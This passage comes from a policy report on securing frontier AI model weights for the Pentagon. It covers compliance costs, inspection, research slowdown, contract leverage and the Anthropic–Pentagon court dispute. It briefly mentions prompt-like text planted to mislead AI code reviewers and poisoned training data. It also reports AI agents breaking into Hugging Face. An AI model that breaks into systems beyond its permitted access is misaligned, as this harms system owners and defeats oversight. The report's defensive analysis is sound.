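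More recent surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, both from August 2026, had similar results (Kovacs 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). Both companies sell products or services to contractors who need to prove compliance, so they benefit from these results.

It is unclear whether outside checks prevent break-ins. GAO's 2026 audit examined how well the Pentagon had planned CMMC, and did not compare attacks on certified and uncertified companies. The Pentagon does not publish contractors' scores, so outsiders cannot make that comparison either. In July 2026 officials asked industry which SP 800-171 requirements meaningfully reduce risk, which suggests that they lack good figures themselves.

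The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic national certificate, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference must arise because careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have fewer break-ins anyway. Cyber Essentials also focuses on five simple controls against common attacks, so the figure is little evidence of whether a standard with 110 requirements would stop a foreign intelligence service.

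Attackers have broken into companies that passed their assessments. The American retailer Target was certified under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards. In 2023 hackers linked to China read emails from the State and Commerce Departments on Microsoft's cloud service, which had federal approval. They used a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created for consumer accounts, so a weakness in the commercial business gave them access to government customers. An attacker could similarly reach an Army model through its developer's release system.

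Outside checks are useful mainly because they expose false or careless statements about compliance. They also give companies a deadline for fixing known faults. Neither benefit depends on the exact requirements, so both would carry over to requirements written for model weights.

### Who could inspect a training cluster

Security requirements for AI developers would need assessors who can tell whether a developer meets them. A lead CMMC assessor must have a relevant professional qualification and at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessments or audits. None of this requires knowledge of how companies train AI models. A good assessor could still check who has administrator accounts, whether the logs are complete and whether the doors lock, but might not notice that a research tool lets anyone download a model's weights in pieces, or that one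 engineer can change the training data without approval.

The Pentagon's inspectors have more authority than private assessors and don't depend on the companies they inspect for business, but their experience is also with controlled unclassified information. The National Security Agency knows the most about how foreign states attack, but its inspectors would be less welcome at a company whose servers hold millions of private conversations. Foreign customers might leave if they thought an American intelligence agency had access to the building. Engineers at rival developers understand the systems best, but no company would let a competitor's staff inspect it.

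A mixed team could overcome some of these problems. The Pentagon could lead it, borrow attack specialists from the NSA and hire former AI engineers who no longer have a financial interest in any developer. The inspectors would need access to security systems and staff, but not to customers' conversations. Assigning ten inspectors to each of five developers would take only 50 people, though they would be hard to recruit on government salaries. The nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at power plants. A similar arrangement would suit a cluster that changes every month far better than a visit every three years would.

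The team could also test defences directly. With senior managers' permission, inspectors could take an ordinary engineer's login and spend two weeks trying to copy a dummy file as large as the model's weights. If they got it out of the building unnoticed, the developer would fail, however good its paperwork was. Inspectors could also submit a harmless but unauthorised change to the training code and see whether a reviewer stopped it. Defences against poisoned training data would be much harder to test, because a developer that caught the inspectors' crude example might still miss a skilled attacker's work.

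Inspectors would themselves be a security risk. After a few visits they would know the weakest point at every leading American developer, so their notes would be a target for foreign intelligence services. They would need clearances and close monitoring, and the Pentagon would have to guard their reports at least as carefully as the developers guard their model weights.

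## What the requirements cost in money and research speed

Security rules require spending on equipment, paperwork and assessors, and they can also slow research. For a large AI developer, assessors would cost little compared with chips and much less than researchers' time, so the delay would matter more than the direct expense. A small supplier may turn down a contract because of the direct expense alone.

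### The direct bill

The Pentagon's CMMC rule (Federal Register, 2024) estimates the cost of proving compliance, but not the cost of meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon reasoned that contractors should have paid for that by the end of 2017. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2025), a proposal to extend similar duties to civilian agencies' suppliers, gives the missing figures.

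| Cost | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting SP 800-171, first year | $175,700 | $683,400 |
| Meeting SP 800-171, each later year | $103,800 | $574,000 |
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Extra security for Level 3, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
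| Extra security for Level 3, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

These are averages across many kinds of business, and the CMMC figures assume that the company passes on the first attempt. Summit 7's *The FAR CUI Rule Just Cleared a Major Hurdle for Publication* gives a separate estimate of $120,000 to $180,000 for a small firm to meet SP 800-171. The two estimates are close, but Summit 7 sells compliance services, so it is not a neutral source on what compliance costs.

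At Level 3, a larger company would pay about 31 times as much to put 24 extra requirements in place as it would pay in the first year for the basic 110. The extra requirements are meant to stop attackers backed by states, so the table gives some idea of how quickly costs rise once a company plans for foreign intelligence services instead of ordinary criminals.

Much of the money at the lower levels goes on paperwork. Cummings reports that universities think managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Universities want lighter rules, but their complaint is plausible, because a contractor has to maintain security plans and overlapping policies and constantly produce evidence for auditors.

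### The same rule for a giant and a small firm

Suppose a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. This is a cautious assumption for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Meeting SP 800-171 and paying for an outside assessment would cost the developer roughly $796,000 in the first year, or about 42 minutes of its spending. Even the first year of Level 3 security would cost less than a day's spending.

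Suppose the small firm that labels the Army's maintenance records for the developer has revenue of $2 million a year, including $300,000 from this subcontract. Complying would cost it about $277,000 in the first year, nearly everything the subcontract brings in. Over three years it would pay about $488,000, or $163,000 a year, so it would have to raise its price by more than half to cover the cost. Level 3 would cost more in the first year than the firm's entire annual revenue.

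The difference arises because most of these costs barely depend on company size. A company with 15 employees needs a security plan, an incident procedure and complete logs, just as a company with 5,000 does. The Pentagon expects a larger company's outside assessment to cost only 13% more than a small one's. It also assumes that small companies hire consultants at $260 an hour for work that a larger company's own IT staff do for $36 to $97 an hour.

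The July 2026 suspension of outside assessments allows the labelling firm to assess itself, which would save it about $67,000 over three years, or 14% of its bill.

AI may be adding a new cost. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group chaired by the security chief of the defence contractor Leidos, argues in *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) that advanced models can now combine several minor software flaws into a serious attack. Companies therefore need to test their systems continuously, preferably with equally good models. The alliance says small suppliers cannot afford this, even though they face state-backed attackers with the money to do it.

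A developer could respond by using fewer and larger suppliers. This might improve security, since fewer companies would hold Army records. But the developer would have less choice, and there may be no larger supplier that can do the work of some specialist firms.

### Secure buildings and idle chips

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would hold a developer's buildings to much the same rules as intelligence agencies' secure rooms, with filtered power and double-doored entrances that let people through one at a time. A builder can fit out a room for a few racks of servers this way, but doing the same for a site that trains frontier models would be a much larger job.

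In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 sites at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably buy chips, power and cooling that developers need anyway, so the extra cost of security would be smaller than the total, but the essay does not give a separate figure for it.

Isolation also wastes computing power, because other teams cannot easily use idle chips on a disconnected network. Suppose the developer spends $6 billion of its $10 billion on computing and reserves 5% of that computing for an isolated cluster that sits idle half the time. The idle time would cost $150 million a year, far more than the compliance bill. Good scheduling could reduce the loss, and a developer that moved all its training onto the isolated network would avoid most of it.

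### How each control slows research

Researchers who study a model's internals often type a command, look at the result and type another. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this inside the weight enclaves, where all code would need testing and signing before it runs. If those steps took an hour, someone who used to try thirty ideas in a day might manage seven or eight. An AI reviewer could work faster, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant text in code to mislead such reviewers.

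The draft does allow quicker work on the disconnected network outside the weight enclaves, where researchers and AI models could run experiments in confined machines before the code had passed full human review. The restrictions might hardly affect a team testing ideas on small models, but they would constantly affect a team examining the largest model, as safety researchers often do. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security able to withstand attacks by states will slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot".

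Approval by two people takes time from both of them. If 200 engineers each make five requests a day and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the average engineer loses 50 minutes a day to other people's requests, about 10% of an eight-hour day. The draft also requires at least one specially vetted "custodian" to take part in any operation on the weights. If only ten custodians handled those 1,000 requests, each would spend almost 17 hours a day reviewing them. The company would have to appoint more custodians, which increases the number of people it must trust, or reduce the number of approvals it needs, mainly by using the restricted interface that RAND recommends at SL3.

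RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. Some thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate work, and others expected severe harm. The effect probably depends partly on what the machines are used for. A limit that forced a thief to spend 100 days extracting a two-terabyte model would let through about 231 kilobytes a second, or roughly 38,000 words. That is enough for about 770 AI agents each writing 50 words a second, so an internal research team might be able to work within the limit, but a public service with millions of users could not.

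Repairs would also take longer. Thiergart and colleagues want two vetted people in the room at all times and an escort for every outside technician, so a part that failed overnight could delay a training run until the right people arrived. Lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an intruder, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A manager who must stop thousands of chips to investigate a suspicious login has a strong incentive to dismiss it as a false alarm.

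Limits on outside software cost more at each level. At SL5, RAND would restrict a company to software written in-house or obtained from an extremely reliable source. Nevo notes that leading developers' code can run to billions of lines, so they could not simply rewrite everything. AI agents could write replacements for many small packages, but someone would still have to check them.

Dividing teams also slows research in less visible ways. A group that cannot see another's results may spend a month on an idea the other group has already found doesn't work. It also gets less help, because colleagues who would have spotted a mistake over lunch don't know about the project.

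The requirements also slow hiring. An engineer who waits the average 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and stays for three years loses 22% of that time unless the company has other useful work for them. Faster clearances would reduce this loss, but citizenship rules would make it take longer to find candidates.

RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their disagreements included how much those measures would cost.

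### How long the highest level would take

Since RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, others have estimated or proposed timelines for achieving it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it could take five years of research and massive investment. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that companies are at least several years from achieving even a reduced version. Nevo proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years, and the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

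Money alone cannot shorten the timeline much, because some of the parts do not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the ordinary processor beside them, and that commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attack. Chip makers plan such features years ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coordinated effort would bring some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years.

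Nevo proposes that the government give developers help they cannot buy. It would share anti-tampering technology that it has previously withheld, help screen staff and test the companies' defences every three months using its own spies' methods.

The Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the task force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. If so, the strongest protection would come too late for the first models that need it most.

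Running a finished model is easier to protect than training one. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can already build SL5 sites for this purpose with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, passes data through one-way devices, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. Operators must accept limited connections, software that rarely changes and few people allowed inside. A military office that needs a dependable model for a fixed task could work within these limits, but a research team could not.

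### Months lost to controls, months lost to theft

If an American developer and its closest Chinese rival currently improve at the same pace, controls that slow the developer's research by 10% would set it back 2.4 months relative to that rival over two years (10% of 24 months).

The size of the gap is uncertain. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a proposal for using AI in physics, gives a common rule of thumb that models with openly published weights trail the best closed models by six months to a year. The strongest open models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates how far China is behind. The best of them had narrowed the gap by the end of 2026, so the table includes a three-month lead.

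| Research slows by | Lost in two years | What remains of a 3-month lead | Of a 6-month lead | Of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 4.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 3 months behind | None | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 9 months behind | 6 months behind | None |

The percentages are guesses, and the equal pace is a convenient assumption. The table may overstate the loss, because a rival that learns by imitating American products would also slow down if those products came out later. It may also understate the loss if each model helps to build the next, because an early delay would then slow every later step.

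Suppose the developer adds no controls, has a six-month lead, and loses its newest model to a Chinese thief. If that model is three months ahead of anything on sale, the rival gains nine months at once. The gain then shrinks, because after nine months the rival's own research would have produced something as good. One theft of an ordinary model would therefore not lose the developer the "years" of advantage that *AI Security Priorities* warns of.

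An intruder who keeps access to a developer's systems can take each new model as it appears, which keeps the developer's lead over rivals close to zero. A stolen model can also help rivals with research. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an article in The Cipher Brief, argues that models built to automate AI research or produce training data could help Chinese developers create their next generation and reach long-term parity. But protecting the weights is not enough to protect the lead, because rivals can also learn the training methods.

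Comparing the two losses requires a guess at how much the controls reduce the risk. Suppose they cut the chance of losing nine months to a theft within two years from 40% to 10%. They would save an average of 2.7 months (30% of nine), so they are worth having if they slow research by less than about 11%. A 25% slowdown would lose six months, more than twice what the controls save. If they instead cut the chance from 10% to 5%, they would save less than half a month, and even a 2% slowdown would be too much.

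Every input here except the two-year period is a guess or a rule of thumb. The result still suggests that a developer should adopt controls that slow research only a little, such as a copy-proof interface, long before it disconnects its whole research network. Measuring harm in months of lead also leaves out sabotage and what a thief could do with a model that finds flaws in other people's software, so a military customer could reasonably accept a larger slowdown than this calculation supports.

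The company may want to give up less for security. Its closest competitor is probably American and perhaps only weeks behind, so a 2.4-month delay could let that competitor overtake it. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, concludes that this is why companies will not adopt SL5 on their own. Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm from poor security: a hidden fault that an enemy saves for wartime does not reduce anyone's profits in peacetime.

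### Cheaper ways to comply

The most familiar saving is an enclave, which the CMMC rule lets a company certify instead of its whole network. The labelling firm might not need its own enclave, because its staff could work on the developer's through a remote screen, and the Army's records would never reach the firm's computers. Somebody could still photograph the screen, however, and the developer would have to monitor people it does not employ. For a frontier developer, the cheap option is an enclave for the model weights inside an otherwise ordinary company network. This protects finished models reasonably well but leaves out research code, training methods and the people who discuss them.

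Automated checks could replace much of the paperwork. Software can compare a system's settings with the rules every hour and save the evidence, so that staff don't spend weeks collecting it before an assessment. The Internet Security Alliance favours continuous checks and wants the government to measure whether they reduce actual harm, which it says CMMC never did. However, software can confirm that two people approved a change but not that the second one read it. An intruder with administrator access may also be able to feed it false readings. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

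Agencies can save companies money by accepting one another's approvals. The Pentagon records CMMC results in a single database, so a contractor does not need a new assessment for each contract. Civilian agencies may still set different requirements. Their 2025 proposal would give contractors eight hours to report a suspected incident involving CUI, while the Pentagon allows 72, so a developer with both kinds of customer would need to prepare for the shorter deadline. When agencies share approvals, one assessor's mistake can affect every customer. An intelligence agency worried about sabotage might also end up relying on an approval from an office that only wanted help with its correspondence. The intelligence agency could accept the common part of the assessment and test separately for sabotage.

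A company can also reserve its strictest security for its most capable models. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommends level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. It accepts "substantial innovation costs" only at level 4, and only if the whole field takes on the same burden. Ordinary products then avoid the strictest requirements, but a company may not know how capable a model is until after training, and by then the weights have spent months under weaker protection. Nevo suggests small secure sites that could take in such a model in an emergency, though they would help only if nobody had already copied it.

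*AI companies aren't planning to secure* suggests that AI will soon do some security work much faster, so companies should spend first on what AI cannot speed up. Buildings and chips seem obvious candidates. A company that postpones the other work saves money but stays vulnerable until that work is done.

Finally, the government could pay some of the costs. The Internet Security Alliance's board discussed loans, tax credits and subsidised security tools for small suppliers. Shared tools would be cheaper than separate ones, but a single flaw could expose every firm that used them. The alliance and the universities also want a "safe harbour" to protect companies from legal penalties if they could show that they had made a proper effort. That would reassure honest firms but weaken the threat of a False Claims Act case, one of the few incentives for careless firms to check their own figures.

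Subsidies for small suppliers would cost little by defence standards. The government could cover the full annual bill of $163,000 for each of a thousand firms like the labelling company for $163 million a year, less than the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers. It would get better value by paying for working protections, such as a ready-made enclave, than by paying for the hours firms spend describing them.

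## Whether AI companies would accept the terms, and what government can do if they refuse

An AI developer can avoid almost all of the rules described so far by turning down the contract. The Pentagon's ability to impose security terms therefore depends on how much the company wants the work and what officials can do if it refuses.

### The bargain as an inequality

A company that looks only to its own interests will accept a contract's security terms if

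V + S > C + D + F

V is the profit on the contract and S is the value of side benefits, such as easier sales to other agencies. Against these, C is the cost of compliance, D is the cost of slower research, and F is the value the company places on the freedoms it gives up, such as choosing its own staff, investors and terms of use. All five are yearly sums.

For a frontier developer, V is small. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, an average of at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's award had the same ceiling. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, so $100 million would have been less than 1% of its revenue. The Pentagon initially committed $1.9 million, which equals about 77 minutes of that revenue. Leading developers have grown quickly since then, which has probably reduced the share further.

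This example uses the developer from the earlier cost estimates, which spends $10 billion a year, and assumes it makes a 30% profit on a contract worth $100 million a year. The table values lost research time at what the company spends on it and leaves out F.

| Security terms | Yearly cost | Side benefits needed before the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| An enclave for government files | $0.8 million | None |
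| The enclave, plus controls on the weights that slow all work by 1% | $101 million | $71 million |
| The enclave, plus an isolated cluster that sits idle half the time | $151 million | $121 million |
| The enclave, plus controls that slow all work by 10% | $1 billion | $971 million |

The profit margin is a guess, but a margin of 60% would change only the size of the gap. A contract like this easily covers the cost of protecting the Army's files, but not the cost of protecting the model, because controls on the training cluster affect the whole business and the contract adds very little to it.

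The Pentagon could persuade companies to accept the terms by spending more on their contracts, paying for the security controls itself, or choosing controls that barely slow down work. It could also threaten companies with penalties if they refuse.

### Why commercial companies stay away from defence work

Security rules are only one of the reasons AI companies refuse national security work, and often not the main one. A company's willingness to do the work can evidently change with the mood of its staff. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Google has since returned to defence work and is now one of the companies putting their models on classified networks.

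Other objections concern money and property. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (October 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, attacked a Senate proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends at any company with a Pentagon procurement contract. The Chamber predicted that some companies would leave defence work entirely. It has an interest in predicting this, but the figures support the prediction for the biggest technology companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $62 billion on buybacks in 2024 and would be very unlikely to give them up for an award capped at $200 million.

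The Chamber also opposed provisions in the House and Senate bills on rights to technical data. Under these provisions, the government could use whatever a contractor delivers for any government purpose, unless the contractor showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to stricter terms. If model weights on a classified network counted as a deliverable, a developer might have to prove that the Pentagon had no right to pass them to a competitor working on another project. Few companies would accept that risk to their most valuable asset.

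Congress has already removed some older obstacles. Under Section 1826 of the 2026 NDAA, "nontraditional" contractors no longer have to certify their costs and prices, follow the government's rules on which costs it will pay, or maintain certain approved business systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Pentagon can withdraw the exemption only if a senior official signs a determination and the department notifies Congress. Section 824 lets companies with no military record cite their commercial work.

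The "nontraditional" category generally covers any company that has not done Pentagon work under the full federal cost-accounting standards in the past year, so a large software company that has sold to the military for years can still qualify. The status gives companies relief from accounting rules, but it does not change the DFARS cybersecurity clause or the requirements for a facility clearance.

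Another part of the law could accidentally weaken future security rules. The Pentagon must draw up a list of contract clauses unique to defence, and it cannot require contractors to pass unlisted clauses down to commercial subcontractors. If it wrote a clause on model weights but forgot to list it, a developer that supplies the military through a cloud company could escape the clause. Officials should be able to list a clause that rests on Section 1513, since the list draws on statutes.

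### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence of what happens when a developer refuses. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DCSA had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and officials had approved Claude for cloud services at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

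Those limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not see what soldiers asked the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

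The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier the final decision, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the objection was reasonable, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

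On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Pentagon offices then received orders to remove the company's products within 180 days.

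### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

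Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond in advance, and had no adequate basis for calling it a saboteur. The Pentagon had originally warned of "backdoors", but Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers.

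The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, so the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that there might be no remote kill switch, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

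Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at people who subvert products by deception, not companies that openly enforce their contracts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to punish Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington thought it acted because the company refused to sign a term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin's explanation fits the public announcements by the president and Hegseth, which came a day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's attitude. But Hegseth had set his deadline over the contract term before that statement.

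The FASCSA exclusion remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

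This dispute was about permitted uses, not security standards. Anthropic already had the clearance and the cloud approvals, and the term it refused would not have made any servers more secure.

Katsas's point about new versions does matter for security, however. Every developer decides how its next model will behave, so the Pentagon relies on each supplier's honesty and on its defences against saboteurs. If a developer refused to let officials check its release system, they could argue that a foreign spy might tamper with the model, which is the kind of hostile act even Henderson thought the law covered. The Pentagon would therefore have a stronger case for excluding a company over bad security than over its terms of use. But exclusion would only remove the model from military systems, and the weights would be as easy to steal as before.

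### Who had the leverage

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

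Even so, Anthropic did not give in. Lin's injunction in late March limited the damage, and the company went ahead with its stock-market listing in November. A smaller company without the money for two lawsuits might well have signed.

The government could not do without Anthropic entirely, either. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency had begun using the model, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. The Pentagon was in a stronger position because it had other suppliers. In May, while the court cases were still undecided, eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. In October Vincent described the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic as "sharply fractured".

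Competition between suppliers may give the Pentagon less leverage over security terms than over usage terms. Allowing a model to be used for any lawful purpose takes little engineering work, so there was usually a supplier willing to agree. Strict controls on a training cluster would slow every supplier, and all of the leading developers might object at once. The Pentagon could exclude one of them, but if it excluded them all, it would lose the technology it wants. Each company would have to decide to object on its own, because competitors that agree on a boycott risk breaking antitrust law.

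That leaves the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not. Crowell & Moring note that the 2026 NDAA extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, so later use depends on Congress renewing it. The government has long used the Act to have its orders filled first. It is much less clear whether the Act could make a company rebuild its research network, and a company forced to do so would have strong reason to do only the minimum.

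### What the industry says about mandates

Technology companies have objected more to the government using its power unpredictably than to security rules themselves. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and two other trade bodies supported Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In a brief to the California court, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and members unsure how to treat products that Claude had helped to make. They feared that the government could, without findings or a hearing, treat their members as it had treated Anthropic.

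After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that FASCSA could become a coercive tool in procurement and that technology firms faced new risks in working with the national security sector. In the inequality, the ruling raises F for companies that have not yet signed, because a developer that becomes a military supplier now has to consider that it could lose customers elsewhere over a later disagreement.

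In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

Developers have asked for help with security and sometimes for rules. Anthropic suggested procurement requirements in 2023 and now wants the whole industry to protect the most capable models at roughly SL4. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites AI companies' calls for the president to confront industrial espionage and "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies". Such statements commit the companies to nothing, but they are consistent with the inequality. Help raises S, and a rule that binds competitors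 lowers the real cost of D, whereas a rule that binds only the company's own contracts does neither.

### The developer without a defence contract

Suppose five developers have equally good models. Four sell to the Pentagon, and the rules in their contracts cut the yearly chance of theft to 5% each. The fifth does no defence work, and its yearly chance of theft is 40%. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is then about 51%, compared with 23% if all five met the rules. These figures are invented, and they make the contract approach look more effective than it would be, because a thief who needs only one model would concentrate on the fifth company.

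Sabotaging the fifth company's model would not endanger soldiers, because they do not use it. A contract clause can therefore deal with most of the sabotage problem, but preventing theft requires a measure that covers every developer with a model worth stealing.

The Anthropic dispute has widened the gap. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Section 1513 applies only to companies with a Pentagon agreement. Unless Anthropic keeps or signs one, the Pentagon would not be able to use a future security clause to tell the company how to guard its weights, even though Anthropic makes some of the most capable models in the world.

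| Approach | Whom it reaches | Legal basis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Pentagon suppliers and the subcontractors it names | Procurement law and the signed agreement | A developer can decline the work |
| Export controls on models | Developers that share a controlled model abroad or with foreigners | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | They regulate sharing, and thieves do not apply for licences |
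| Licensing or a general security law | Every developer above a set threshold | A new act of Congress | Slow to pass and quick to go out of date |
| Voluntary agreements with government help | Willing developers | Agencies' existing powers | A developer can hold back or leave |
| State-run facilities | Developers that train or store models there | Funding from Congress, plus contracts | Copies that serve the public stay outside |
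| British certification and facility clearance | Suppliers to the Ministry of Defence | Contract conditions | The same gap as in the United States, with a smaller customer |

### Export controls on models

Export controls are the fastest of these tools. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order to Anthropic by letter, without a new law or public consultation, and the order did not depend on any defence contract.

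Officials could use the same power to improve security by granting licences only to developers that protect their weights. The Biden administration issued a similar rule in January 2025. It would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to much of the world, and set security conditions for the foreign data centres that held them. That May, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was repealing the rule.

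Export controls give the government leverage because nearly every developer has foreign staff and customers, but they are a crude tool. A licence can cover the training cluster only indirectly, by making its security a condition of permission to sell abroad, and a broad order harms customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon when it received the June order. Whatever the department's reasons, other developers could fairly wonder whether their own licences would depend on staying on good terms with the government.

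### Licensing or a general security law

Congress could regulate every leading developer directly, through either a licensing system or a security law. Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before it trained or released a model above some threshold. A less restrictive security law would let the company go ahead without permission but require it to protect its weights and admit inspectors. The security law would provide most of the protection against theft, because a regulator can check who is able to copy a model without having to approve the model itself.

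Interest in general legislation has grown since OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill and have a committee take it up in September. Limiting outgoing data helps both to contain an AI system and to protect its weights from spies.

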